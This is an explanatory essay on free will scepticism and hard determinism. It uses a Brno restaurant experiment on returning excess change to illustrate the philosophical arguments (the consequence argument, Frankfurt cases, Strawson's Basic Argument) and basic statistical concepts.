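# Is free will an illusion? The hard-determinist case and what believing it does to people

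## The two questions and the terms they need

Free will here means the control over action that a person would need to deserve blame or praise. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone has it. Those who deny it include Baruch Spinoza in the seventeenth century and, more recently, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso. Their critics have often feared that this view would do harm if people came to believe it. Since 2008, psychologists have tested that fear by giving volunteers a text that denies free will and then checking whether they cheat more, help less or try less hard than other people.

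A small act of dishonesty shows what is in dispute. In October 2019, waiters in two restaurants in the Czech city of Brno gave customers who paid in cash either 20 crowns (about €0.80) or 100 crowns (about €4) too much change, while a researcher watched from near the bar. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021), in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, report that 153 of the 219 customers returned the money. One of the 66 who did not might have been a woman who counted her change, saw the extra 100 crowns and walked out with them.

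Could she deserve blame for that? The answer depends on what kind of control people have over what they do, which philosophers try to settle by argument. A separate question, which only observation can answer, is whether more customers would keep the money if they believed that nobody ever deserves blame. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues raise this second question in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will* when they ask what would happen if belief in free will turned out to be an illusion.

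Answering one question doesn't answer the other. If people who disbelieve in free will turned out to pocket the money twice as often, that wouldn't change whether the premises in the philosophers' arguments are true. A person can also deny that free will exists and still fear the effects of disbelief. Saul Smilansky, whose position is called illusionism, thinks that people lack the kind of free will that requires an open future, and that it would be better to leave their belief in it alone.

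### Determinism, and why it is not fatalism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, this requires a well-defined state of the world at any given time and laws of nature that hold at all places and times. Determinism is true if S(t), a complete description of the world at time t, and L, the laws, together logically entail S(t′) for every later time t′.

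If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that this customer leaves the restaurant in 2019 with 100 crowns too many. The immediate causes (she is short of money, the waiter is busy, nobody seems to be looking) are her reasons, and they don't look like a threat to her freedom. The worry starts when the chain of causes runs back to a time before she was born, such as 1900.

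Nobody knows whether determinism is true, and people disagree about whether anyone could know. Many philosophers think the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics counts against determinism, but physicists have not agreed on an interpretation, and some rivals, such as Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic.

Determinism also differs from predictability. The two have been easy to confuse since the early nineteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present positions and forces. Determinism could be true even though no intelligence inside the world could have the computing power to do this. A restaurant owner who knew the Brno figures could forecast fairly well how many customers in a hundred would return an extra 100 crowns, but the forecast's success would not be evidence for determinism.

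Confusing determinism with fatalism does more harm. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will come about whatever one does. Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BCE) presents the ancient Idle Argument, or Lazy Argument, roughly like this: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor; if you are fated not to recover, you will not, whether or not you call one; one or the other is fated, so calling the doctor is useless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, had already rejected this argument in the third century BCE. He replied that some outcomes depend on what leads up to them. Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife. Similarly, you may be fated to recover *because* you call the doctor, and then the call is fated too.

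Chrysippus's reply also applies to the restaurant case. If determinism is true and the money goes back into the till, that is because a customer noticed it, thought about it and handed it back. If she had thought differently, the money would have gone elsewhere. Her deliberation is one of the causes, so determinism is no reason to skip it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says the reply is right but defeats only this one argument, and that fatalism might still be a problem for rational deliberation in some other way.

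The distinction matters for the experiments. Tamler Sommers, himself a sceptic about free will, thinks people who ask "why bother getting up in the morning?" are confusing scepticism with fatalism. Richard Holton suggests in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will* that people who hear about determinism may conclude that effort is futile, and that this conclusion, rather than any view about what people deserve, could weaken their moral motivation. If he is right, an experimenter who tells people that determinism is true and then catches them cheating may have measured the effect of a misunderstanding. Philosophers use the term "bypassing" for a closely related misreading, that a person's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what the person does.

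### Free will and basic desert

Specialists use "free will" in several senses. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, distinguishes between the ability to have refrained from what one did, the absence of causal determination by factors beyond one's control, and the ability to act on reasons. The customer plainly has the last of these. Many contemporary philosophers avoid the ambiguity by defining free will as the control a person needs to be morally responsible, as we did at the start of this section. A few, such as John Martin Fischer, prefer to treat free will and moral responsibility as separate topics.

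But "morally responsible" is also ambiguous, and Pereboom's definition of basic desert has become the common reference point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it from his 2014 work. In this sense, a person is responsible for an action if it is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood it was wrong, and praise if she understood it was exemplary. The desert is basic because she would deserve the blame or praise "just because she has performed the action", not because blaming or praising her would do some good or because people have agreed on rules that call for it.

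A study by Procházka and colleagues illustrates the condition about understanding. They dropped two customers from their sample because the customers never looked at their change. Nobody would blame those two for keeping it, whether or not people have free will.

Caruso and Stephen Morris proposed a thought experiment to isolate what "basic" means. An all-knowing judge deals with people after their death, when reward and punishment can no longer teach, deter or protect anyone. Anyone who thinks it would be appropriate for this judge to treat the customer who kept the money even slightly worse than one who returned it believes in basic desert. A person who rejects basic desert may still have excellent reasons for wanting the restaurant to ask for its money back.

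### The positions and who holds them

| View | What it holds | What it implies for the customer who keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Free will can exist even if determinism is true | She may deserve blame, even if the distant past settled what she would do |
| Incompatibilism | Free will cannot exist if determinism is true | If the distant past settled it, she does not deserve blame; whether it did is a further question |
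| Libertarianism (no relation to the political doctrine) | People have free will, and it requires determinism to be false | She can deserve blame, because the past and the laws left it open what she would do |
| Hard determinism | Determinism is true, and therefore nobody has free will | The past settled it, so she does not deserve blame |
| Hard incompatibilism (Pereboom's view) | People lack free will whether or not determinism is true | She does not deserve blame; if chance played a part, chance gave her no more control |
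| Free will scepticism | The family of views that deny free will or doubt that anyone has it, including hard determinism and hard incompatibilism | She does not deserve blame, or nobody is in a position to say that she does |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces one version of compatibilism through Thomas Hobbes and David Hume to Moritz Schlick, who wrote in 1930 that freedom is the opposite of compulsion. A person is unfree when someone locks her up or points a gun at her. Nobody compelled the customer, and she did what she wanted. On this account, "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have returned the money if she had chosen to.

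A well-known weakness of the account is that a person with an overwhelming compulsion to steal might also have returned the money *if* she had chosen to, yet it seems clear that she could not have done otherwise. Later compatibilists have looked for better accounts. Incompatibilists object to the whole approach because the ability they have in mind is the ability to act differently given exactly the same past.

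The latest figures on what philosophers believe about free will come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, put the question to academic philosophers around the world, and 1,758 answered. Of these, 59.16% chose compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% "no free will"; the rest chose none of the three. Among philosophers in departments comparable to those in the first survey, the share choosing "no free will" fell slightly, from 12.24% in 2009 to 10.03% in 2020.

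Sceptics are therefore a minority, but not a fringe. The figures are weaker evidence of views on basic desert than they seem, because the question didn't define "free will". Schlick, for example, would presumably have chosen "compatibilism", but he agreed with sceptics on the point they care about most, since he thought that no civilised society should still defend punishment as retaliation for past wrongs.

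### What sceptics leave standing

Sceptics reject only a narrow idea, basic desert. Caruso and Pereboom note in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that some sceptics find the idea incoherent, while others find it coherent but at odds with the best philosophical and scientific theories. Either view requires giving up resentment, indignation and punishment justified only by past wrongdoing, but most of our other moral attitudes and practices can stay.

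A sceptic can still hold that the customer acted wrongly and for reasons. The owner can ask her, "Why did you decide to do that?" Philosophers call this kind of responsibility answerability. A person is answerable for an act when it is connected to her capacity for judgement in a way that entitles others to demand a justification. If her reasons turn out to be poor, the owner can ask for an apology and expect her to change. Pereboom bases this practice on three forward-looking aims: protecting people from further harm, reconciling the parties, and improving the wrongdoer's character. He can pursue these aims without supposing that she deserves to suffer.

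Deterrence can still be justified on similar grounds. The owner may ban her from the restaurant, and a court may fine a thief, if this prevents further thefts. Bruce Waller adds what he calls take-charge responsibility, the kind a person accepts when she agrees to organise a conference. She can run it and enjoy running it, but it does not follow that she deserves blame if it fails.

It is debatable how much of ordinary blame this view preserves. R. Jay Wallace objected that an earlier forward-looking theory, proposed by J. J. C. Smart in 1961, leaves out the attitudes that make up blame. Those attitudes are about one person and what she did, whereas a policy aimed at good results has to consider everyone it might influence. In exceptional cases, such a policy could even recommend blaming someone known to be innocent. Pereboom's version is less vulnerable to this objection because we demand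 an explanation from the person who did the act, but he too gives up the idea that she simply deserves blame.

### What the experiments need

The Brno study was about money, not beliefs about free will, but it contains in simple form nearly everything needed to understand the experiments on those beliefs.

The Brno study tested whether customers return a large sum more often than a small one. The best way to find out is random assignment, in which something like a coin toss decides who gets which sum, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. The waiters were supposed to alternate between 20 and 100 crowns but could not keep it up when the restaurants were busy. If they tended, without noticing, to give the larger sum to customers who looked honest, that could explain part of the result.

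Of the customers who received 100 crowns too much, 80% returned the money, against 62% of those who received 20. An effect size puts such a gap on a common scale by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Score each customer 1 for returning the money and 0 for keeping it. The group averages are then 0.80 and 0.62, and the standard deviation within the groups is about 0.45, so

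d = (0.80 − 0.62) / 0.45 = 0.40.

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some studies report g, which is d with a minor correction for small samples.

The p-value for the gap in Brno was .003, which means that if the amount of money made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about three of every thousand such experiments. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, it cannot give the probability that there is one, though people commonly misread it as a 0.3% chance that the hypothesis is false. A confidence interval is often more informative. Overall, 70% of the customers returned the money, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 76%. A procedure that produces such intervals will capture the true figure in 95 out of 100 studies. The interval for the gap between the two groups is much wider, from about 6 to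 about 30 percentage points, so with 219 customers one can be fairly confident that there is an effect but still know little about its size.

The study was also a replication, a repeat of an earlier experiment to see whether its result holds up. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) reported the original experiment, run in Israel, where 128 of 192 customers kept the money. Far more people were honest in Brno, but in both places people returned the larger sum more often than the smaller one, which was the effect the replication set out to test. The Israeli team had expected the opposite, and surprising results from a single study are the ones that most need repeating. Several well-known findings about dishonesty had already failed to replicate.

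Procházka and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they recorded their hypothesis and plan beforehand. They planned to stop collecting data at the end of the day on which they passed 214 customers. Without such a record, researchers can keep collecting data until the p-value is low enough, or try several analyses and report the one that worked. Preregistration does not help with results that are never published. Small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, which is one source of what statisticians call small-study bias.

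A psychologist who hands out an anti-free-will text, a passage or set of statements that denies free will, cannot see whether the reader believes it. Researchers therefore add a manipulation check, a questionnaire that tests whether the text changed the belief it was meant to change. It makes sense to look for a downstream effect, a change in behaviour that follows from the changed belief, only after this check. In the restaurant example, researchers would give a random half of the customers an anti-free-will text and the other half a neutral one, measure what they now believe, hand all of them too much change, and count who returns it. If the text had not changed the belief and both groups were equally honest, we would learn almost nothing about what disbelief does.

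A change in people's questionnaire answers might not reflect a change in what they believe. Volunteers who read an essay against free will and then answer questions about free will can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The customers in Brno, by contrast, did not know they were in a study.

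## Hard determinism from Spinoza to the consequence argument, 1677 to 1983

Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics*, which his friends published in 1677, the year he died, is one of the first full statements of hard determinism in modern philosophy. Spinoza held that nothing in nature is contingent, because everything follows from God, whom he identified with nature, as strictly as the properties of a triangle follow from what a triangle is. A cause determines each act of the human will, another cause determines that one, and so on without end. He thought people believe they are free because they are aware of their wishes but not of what produced them. In a letter of 1674, he imagined a stone that becomes conscious in mid-flight and thinks it is flying because it wants to.

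Spinoza's view goes further than determinism, since he thought that the past could not have been different either. He also expected the doctrine to do people good, because those who accepted it would stop hating and mocking one another for things that had to happen.

Paul-Henri Thiry, Baron d'Holbach, started from physics instead. In *The System of Nature* (1770) he argued that a human being is wholly physical and obeys the same laws as everything else. A thirsty man who sees a fountain cannot help wanting to drink. If someone tells him the water is poisoned, he holds back. Onlookers call this freedom, but his restraint is as necessary as his thirst, because the fear of death is now the stronger motive. An opponent might offer to prove his freedom by jumping out of a window. D'Holbach replied that the wish to win the argument would then cause the jump. This reply is clever but too easy, because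 whatever a person does, someone can afterwards call the motive behind it the strongest.

William James coined the name "hard determinism" in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, a lecture he gave to Harvard divinity students in 1884. He called the old determinists hard because they did not shrink from words like "fatality". He called his contemporaries soft because they accepted determinism but claimed that its real name was freedom, by which they meant acting without outside constraint, acting rightly, or accepting the law of the whole. James called this "a quagmire of evasion". He thought people were obviously free in any of those senses on some occasions and not on others, and he cared about whether a different choice could have occurred in place of the one that did. His charge is fair against anyone who only relabels necessity, but less fair to a compatibilist who has reasons for thinking that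 blame depends only on freedom from constraint.

James had a thought experiment against determinism itself. He leaves a hall and walks home along Divinity Avenue. The powers that govern the universe then erase the ten minutes of his walk and return him to the door of the hall. Everything else is the same, but this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to say that one of these walks was impossible from eternity, yet no spectator could tell which. James admitted that this does not refute determinism, because what happened is no evidence of what else could have happened.

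James therefore turned to regret. Anyone who regrets a brutal murder thinks it ought not to have happened, so a determinist who regrets it must think that what ought to have happened was impossible. If he gives up the regret as a mistake, he faces a similar problem, because the mistake was also unavoidable. James found a world with real chances more rational than either alternative. But he had told his audience at the start that he would assume that the more rational-seeming of two conceptions is the truer, and that moral demands on the world count for as much as the scientist's demand for uniformity. A listener who did not accept those assumptions could find determinism bleak and still believe it.

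The hard determinist's argument has two premises:

1. Determinism is true.
2. Free will requires determinism to be false.

It follows that nobody has free will. The two premises need different kinds of support, and since James's day one has become more widely accepted and the other less.

### Is determinism true?

When d'Holbach wrote, Newton's mechanics made determinism look like ordinary science. Quantum mechanics undermined that support in the 1920s. On the standard interpretation, the theory gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour, and one of two atoms in exactly the same state may decay while the other does not. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a deterministic alternative, in which every particle has a definite position at all times and a wave guides its motion. In Bohm's theory, the probabilities reflect ignorance of the particles'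 exact starting positions. Because it reproduces the statistical predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, experiments have not settled which theory is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites doubts raised by quantum mechanics as the main reason hard determinism has so few defenders left.

Ted Honderich, one of those few, argues that even if there is chance at the smallest scale, causal laws still govern choices and the brain's electrochemical activity: "It's all cause and effect in what you might call real life." Chance events among huge numbers of particles do usually average out, but a single decaying atom can make a Geiger counter click. Whether anything in the brain works like that is a question for neuroscientists.

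Honderich's reply has another gap. Suppose the brain of the Brno customer who kept the extra 100 crowns worked deterministically all evening, but a chance event in 1950 affected whether her parents ever met. Then the state of the world in 1900 did not settle what she would do in 2019. To trace her act back beyond her birth, Honderich has to add that nobody had any choice about the chance events along the way. That seems true, but the argument then no longer rests on determinism alone, because it also needs a claim about what is up to people. Many later sceptics have gone further and dropped the first premise, as Pereboom does with hard incompatibilism.

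### The consequence argument

A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* divides the premise that free will requires determinism to be false into three claims. The first is that if determinism is true, earlier causes necessitate every human action. The second is that if earlier causes necessitate every human action, nobody could have acted otherwise. The third is that a person has free will only if she could have acted otherwise. Compatibilists usually deny the second or the third.

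In the 1960s most philosophers thought that Hobbes, Hume and their successors had settled the matter. Peter van Inwagen heard this in 1965 as a first-year graduate student at the University of Rochester, and immediately responded with an argument that he then had great trouble publishing. In *Thinking about Free Will*, he says the referees rejected it because they were sure its conclusion was false. The argument appeared in a journal in 1975 and, at full length, in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*.

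Van Inwagen uses "free will" to mean only that people deciding between two incompatible courses of action are sometimes able to take either. This definition leaves open whether they need that ability to deserve blame.

Van Inwagen's basic idea applies to the restaurant customer. Suppose determinism is true and she will keep the money, but she is still able to return it. Then she is able to bring about a future that will not happen. That future would have to be disconnected from the actual past, follow from a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or unfold under different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that she can't arrange any of these.

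The formal version makes every step explicit. Write □p for "p is necessarily true", and p → q for "if p, then q". The new piece of notation is the operator N:

N p = p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p.

Two rules govern it.

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer N p. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that 7 is a prime number.
- **Beta:** from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. If nobody has a choice about p, or about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

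Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some moment before people existed. The moment must be that early because people alive in the 1890s may have had a choice about the state of the world in 1900. Let L be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let P be the truth that the customer keeps the money.

| Line | Where it comes from | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. □((P₀ & L) → P) | Determinism | Necessarily, if the world was once in that ancient state and these are the laws, she keeps the money |
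| 2. □(P₀ → (L → P)) | Line 1, by logic | Necessarily, if the world was once in that state, then, if these are the laws, she keeps the money |
| 3. N(P₀ → (L → P)) | Line 2 and Alpha | Nobody has or ever had a choice about that connection |
| 4. N P₀ | Premise | Nobody has or ever had a choice about the ancient state of the world |
| 5. N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4 and Beta | Nobody has or ever had a choice about whether, if these are the laws, she keeps the money |
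| 6. N L | Premise | Nobody has or ever had a choice about the laws of nature |
| 7. N P | Lines 5 and 6 and Beta | She keeps the money, and nobody, herself included, has or ever had a choice about it |

Any other truth could replace P, so if the argument works and determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The only assumptions besides determinism are lines 4 and 6 and the two rules, Alpha and Beta. Alpha has hardly any critics, and for years most of the debate was about Beta.

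### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a case in which Beta seems to lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose that a waiter could have tossed a coin but did not. He had no choice about the fact that the coin did not land heads, because nothing he could have done would have ensured heads. For the same reason, he had no choice about the fact that it did not land tails. But he did have a choice about whether both were true, since a toss would have made one of them false.

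Alpha and Beta together imply that he had no such choice. The formula p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta to this result and N p gives N(q → (p & q)). Applying Beta again, with N q, gives N(p & q), which is false. Since Alpha looks safe, Beta must be at fault.

Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, separates two readings of "having a choice". On the first, N p means that p is true and nobody is or ever was able to do anything such that, if they did it, p *would* be false. The coin case relies on this reading. The second reading replaces "would" with "might". The waiter was able to toss the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so N p is not true on the second reading and the counterexample fails.

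Van Inwagen adopted the "might" reading, though he said he was less confident of the new Beta than he had once been of the old. He may have been too cautious. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) derives the repaired rule from a small part of the standard logic of "if this were so, that would be so" statements, plus ordinary rules for "everyone" and "everything". In outline, the proof assumes that p would still be true whatever anyone did, and that the same holds for "if p, then q". If someone performed any action they are able to perform, both would be true, so q would be true as well. That holds for every such action, so nobody has a choice about q. This logic comes from David Lewis, van Inwagen's most important critic.

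The coin case may not refute the original rule. Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, argues that the case succeeds only if one rejects a principle called conditional excluded middle. Under this principle, either the coin in the waiter's pocket would have landed heads if he had tossed it, or it would not have landed heads if he had tossed it. If Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which includes the principle, is right, there was one particular side on which the coin would have landed. The waiter could have brought that result about by tossing it, so either N p or N q was false.

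Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, finds a different fault in the "would" reading. Suppose the waiter tosses the coin and it lands tails. On the usual logic of conditionals, it follows that if he tossed it, it would land tails, so the "would" reading implies that he was able to make it land tails. Yet everyone who uses the example insists that tossing a coin gives a person no control over how it lands. Either that claim or the "would" reading must be rejected, and if the reading is rejected, the objection to Beta fails too.

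*The Consequence Argument*, a book chapter, replaces Beta with a weaker rule: if nobody has a choice about p, and p *necessarily* implies q, then nobody has a choice about q. The argument then takes three lines, but it needs the premise that nobody has a choice about the ancient past and the laws taken together. The coin example shows that such joint claims do not follow automatically from the separate ones. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, avoid rules of this kind. They assume that a person cannot do anything such that, if she did it, the past would have been different, and likewise for the laws. If determinism is true and the customer had returned the money, either the past or the laws would have been different, so they conclude that she could not have returned it. That last step looks too quick, because it does not follow that the past in particular would have been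 different, or that the laws would have been. Similarly, if the waiter had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails, but it does not follow that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails.

The logic of the consequence argument is more secure than it was in 1996. On the "might" reading the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute line 4 or line 6. Hausmann leaves open whether those lines are true.

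### Lewis and the broken law

The repair makes lines 4 and 6 stronger, and so harder to defend. Line 6 becomes the claim that nobody can do anything such that the actual laws *might* be false. Followers of Hume, who think that laws of nature merely describe what happens over the whole history of the world, have no reason to accept this. The history isn't finished, so whatever the customer does, something might happen later that breaks the pattern. Gustafsson therefore uses the "might" reading only for the past. He proves that the argument remains valid if line 6 keeps the weaker "would" reading. To escape this version, a compatibilist must hold that somebody is able to do something such that the laws *would* be false.

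Lewis had accepted that in 1981, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* On his view, the customer was able to return the money even if determinism is true. If she had returned it, some small event just before her decision, perhaps an extra nerve cell firing, would have violated the laws that actually hold. She would not have caused this event, which Lewis called a divergence miracle, because it would have been over before she acted. Lewis therefore distinguished the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken, from the ability to break a law by one's own act, for example by throwing a stone faster than light. Nobody has the second ability, and compatibilists don't need it.

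Lewis used this distinction to say where the argument goes wrong. He was answering an earlier version, about what a person "could have rendered false". Two of its premises, as *van Inwagen on Free Will* sets them out, are that nobody could have rendered the laws false, and that anyone who could have rendered the past and the laws *jointly* false could have rendered the laws false. If rendering the laws false means breaking them by one's own act, Lewis accepts the first premise and denies the second. If it means only doing something such that a law would have been broken, he denies the first and accepts the second. Van Inwagen's argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense.

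The reply depends on the timing of the miracle. Lewis holds the distant past fixed but allows the last moments before the decision to differ. Carl Ginet and Michael Huemer objected that we cannot change the past because it is past, however recent it is. If the customer cannot now change what happened in 1900, she cannot change what happened a second ago either. Gustafsson builds on this objection by arguing that if everything is held fixed up to the instant of her choice, no earlier miracle can occur, so her own act would have to break the laws. Lewis wanted to avoid attributing that ability to her. Her character and deliberation would also have been the same, so they could not explain why she acted differently, and her returning the money would look like luck.

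Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, raises a further objection to combining determinism with a belief in free will. Suppose it is causally determined that Tim will drink three martinis tonight. A determinist who believes in free will says that Tim is able to stop at two, even though he won't do so unless a causally impossible event happens first. Van Inwagen calls this the power to work miracles, but he also has an argument that doesn't depend on that label. Suppose you hold this view and have somehow learned that you will answer "yes" to an important question next week. A friend begs you to promise to say "no". You can't honestly promise, since you won't say "no" unless something impossible happens. But on your own theory you are *able* to say it, so you still need an excuse for refusing to promise.

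Van Inwagen also says how he would reply if he were a compatibilist: he would accept the consequence and show that it is harmless. Nobody would ever see one of these miracles, because if it is determined that Tim will have three martinis, it is also determined that he will not use his ability to stop at two. Similarly, even if it is determined that a pane of glass will never break, it would break if someone threw a brick at it, and in that case it would not have been determined that it never breaks. Van Inwagen does not think either side can refute the other here. But the parallel helps the compatibilist less than it seems to, because nobody blames a pane of glass for staying whole, and we want to know whether Tim's unused ability is the kind that could make him deserve blame.

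### Frankfurt and the move to sources

Van Inwagen himself came to see only a loose connection between blame and the ability to do otherwise. He argued that if Beta is valid, so is a version of it restricted to one person at one time. A customer who finds keeping the money morally indefensible has no choice, at that moment, about finding it so. Van Inwagen thinks she also has no choice about the fact that if she finds it indefensible, she won't keep it. So she has no choice about returning the money. By this reasoning, even if determinism is false, people can do otherwise only on the rare occasions when their reasons leave them torn. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thanked him for reducing incompatibilism to absurdity. Fischer and Ravizza deny that incompatibilists must accept his conclusion.

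Van Inwagen's answer was that a person can deserve blame for something she could not help, provided that she had a free choice about something relevant earlier. We blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian even if he was unable to swerve, because earlier in the evening he could have avoided getting drunk.

Harry Frankfurt had argued against the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, both sides in the debate usually took this principle for granted until about fifty years ago. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) suspected that it owes its appeal to cases of coercion. We excuse a man who acts under a terrible threat and say that he had no alternative, so we assume that he is excused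 because he had no alternative.

Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. In one example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a dreadful penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original reasons, so he seems as responsible as he would have been without it. A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it would be strange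 to excuse him, since Black played no part in his decision.

Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative, though a slight one. Black has to rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and as *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Jones might have shown a different sign. Frankfurt suggested a facial twitch as the sign, which does not seem like an alternative that blame could depend on. The sign's reliability raises a more serious problem. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise. If it does, something had settled the decision before Jones made it, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. Frankfurt answered in a footnote that any decision has earlier phases with causal links to later ones, and that these phases need not be determined by what came before. That answer will satisfy only those who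 think Jones can be responsible for a decision his earlier state made inevitable.

Van Inwagen thinks that Frankfurt's examples do refute the principle, if it means anything at all. He holds that people are responsible for the results of their acts, and he replaced the principle with another, that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. If Black were in the Brno restaurant, ready to make sure that the customer kept the money, the till would be 100 crowns short whatever she decided. By van Inwagen's principle, she would not be responsible for the shortage unless she could have prevented it earlier. Many people would say that she was responsible if she walked out with the money for her own reasons and without Black's help.

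Even if Frankfurt is right about Jones, compatibilism does not follow. John Martin Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Black leaves Jones without an alternative but plays no part in what Jones does. If determinism is true, the ancient past and the laws of nature leave the customer without an alternative and also produce her decision. Frankfurt drew much the same distinction at the beginning of his paper, between circumstances that merely make an act unavoidable and circumstances that also bring it about.

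Incompatibilists have since divided over why determinism rules out free will. Leeway incompatibilists still say that it takes away the ability to do otherwise. Source incompatibilists say that it prevents people from being the ultimate source of their actions, whatever alternatives they have. Much of the later sceptical literature, including Pereboom's manipulation argument, is about sources. This makes the sceptic's case depend less on how physicists interpret quantum mechanics than the consequence argument did. If the customer's greed came from chance events rather than the ancient past, she is no more the source of it.

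## Arguments that do not depend on determinism, 1986 to 2011

Since the 1980s, most sceptics have stopped relying on determinism because they think chance would threaten free will just as much. If a chance event in the Brno customer's brain tipped her towards keeping the extra 100 crowns, she had no more control over that event than over the state of the world in 1900. A libertarian therefore has to show how chance could add to a person's control, and sceptics doubt that anyone can.

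### The Basic Argument

The British philosopher Galen Strawson set out what he calls the Basic Argument in his 1986 book *Freedom and Belief*. *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (Strawson, 1994) restates it and credits its central thought to Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote in 1886 that nothing can be the cause of itself. Nietzsche compared people who want ultimate responsibility for their actions to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

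Imagine that the customer who kept the money is ashamed of it. She spends a year trying to become more honest, and the next time a waiter gives her too much change she hands it back. She seems to deserve some praise, perhaps more than a person who has always found honesty easy. Strawson's argument that she does not has ten steps:

1. She returns the money for a reason, not by reflex or mindless habit.
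2. What a person does for a reason depends on how she is, mentally. The customer returns the money because she now cares about honesty.
3. So to be truly responsible for returning it, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in certain mental respects. Here the one that matters is her honesty.
4. To be truly responsible for her honesty, she must have consciously chosen to become honest, and succeeded. So far she passes.
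5. But she could make that choice only in the light of preferences and values she already had. Strawson calls these principles of choice P1. Hers were a dislike of shame and a wish to be someone her daughter could trust.
6. If her choice is to make her truly responsible for her honesty, she must be truly responsible for having P1.
7. So she must have chosen P1 as well, consciously and for reasons.
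8. To choose P1 she needed earlier principles, P2. Perhaps at fifteen she decided to care about being trusted because she admired an aunt whom everyone trusted.
9. She must then have chosen P2 in the light of P3, P3 in the light of P4, and so on. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices.
10. Nobody can do that, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

In a real life the series is short, because it soon reaches early childhood, when a person's wishes and fears come from her genes and upbringing.

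Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he denies that this makes them truly responsible for the result, because whether they try, and how far they succeed, depends on what they were like before. If the customer protests that she worked hard to change, he replies, in an encyclopedia article reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, that people who struggle to be good are lucky to have a character that disposes them to struggle. A random event in her brain that made her shame last longer than usual would not make her responsible either, because she did not choose it. He concludes that it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the colour of their hair.

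Strawson says that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years, but he thinks that agreeing with it changes very little. In his example, a person is about to spend her last ten-pound note on a cake when she sees someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. She will feel that the choice is entirely up to her, even if she accepts every step above. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Strawson says that the impossibility of ultimate responsibility can be proved "with complete certainty" but that he can't really accept it himself.

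### Must she have made her own character?

Most critics attack step 3, the claim that the customer is responsible for returning the money only if she is responsible for her honesty. Alfred Mele and Randolph Clarke suggest that an act can be up to a person even if her mental makeup is not. John Martin Fischer objects that Strawson demands total control. The customer could not have returned the money if the sun had gone out that morning, and she had no control over the sun, but nobody thinks she deserves less credit because of this.

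The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports replies by Michael Istvan to all three. Against Fischer, he points out that the Basic Argument does not require responsibility for every factor that contributed to the act. He is correct, since step 3 concerns only the part of a person's mind that explains what she did. Against Mele and Clarke, he says it is highly counterintuitive that a person could be responsible for an act when no factor contributing to it was up to her. This reply is weaker, because he appeals to an intuition that Mele and Clarke don't find decisive and gives them no new reason to share it.

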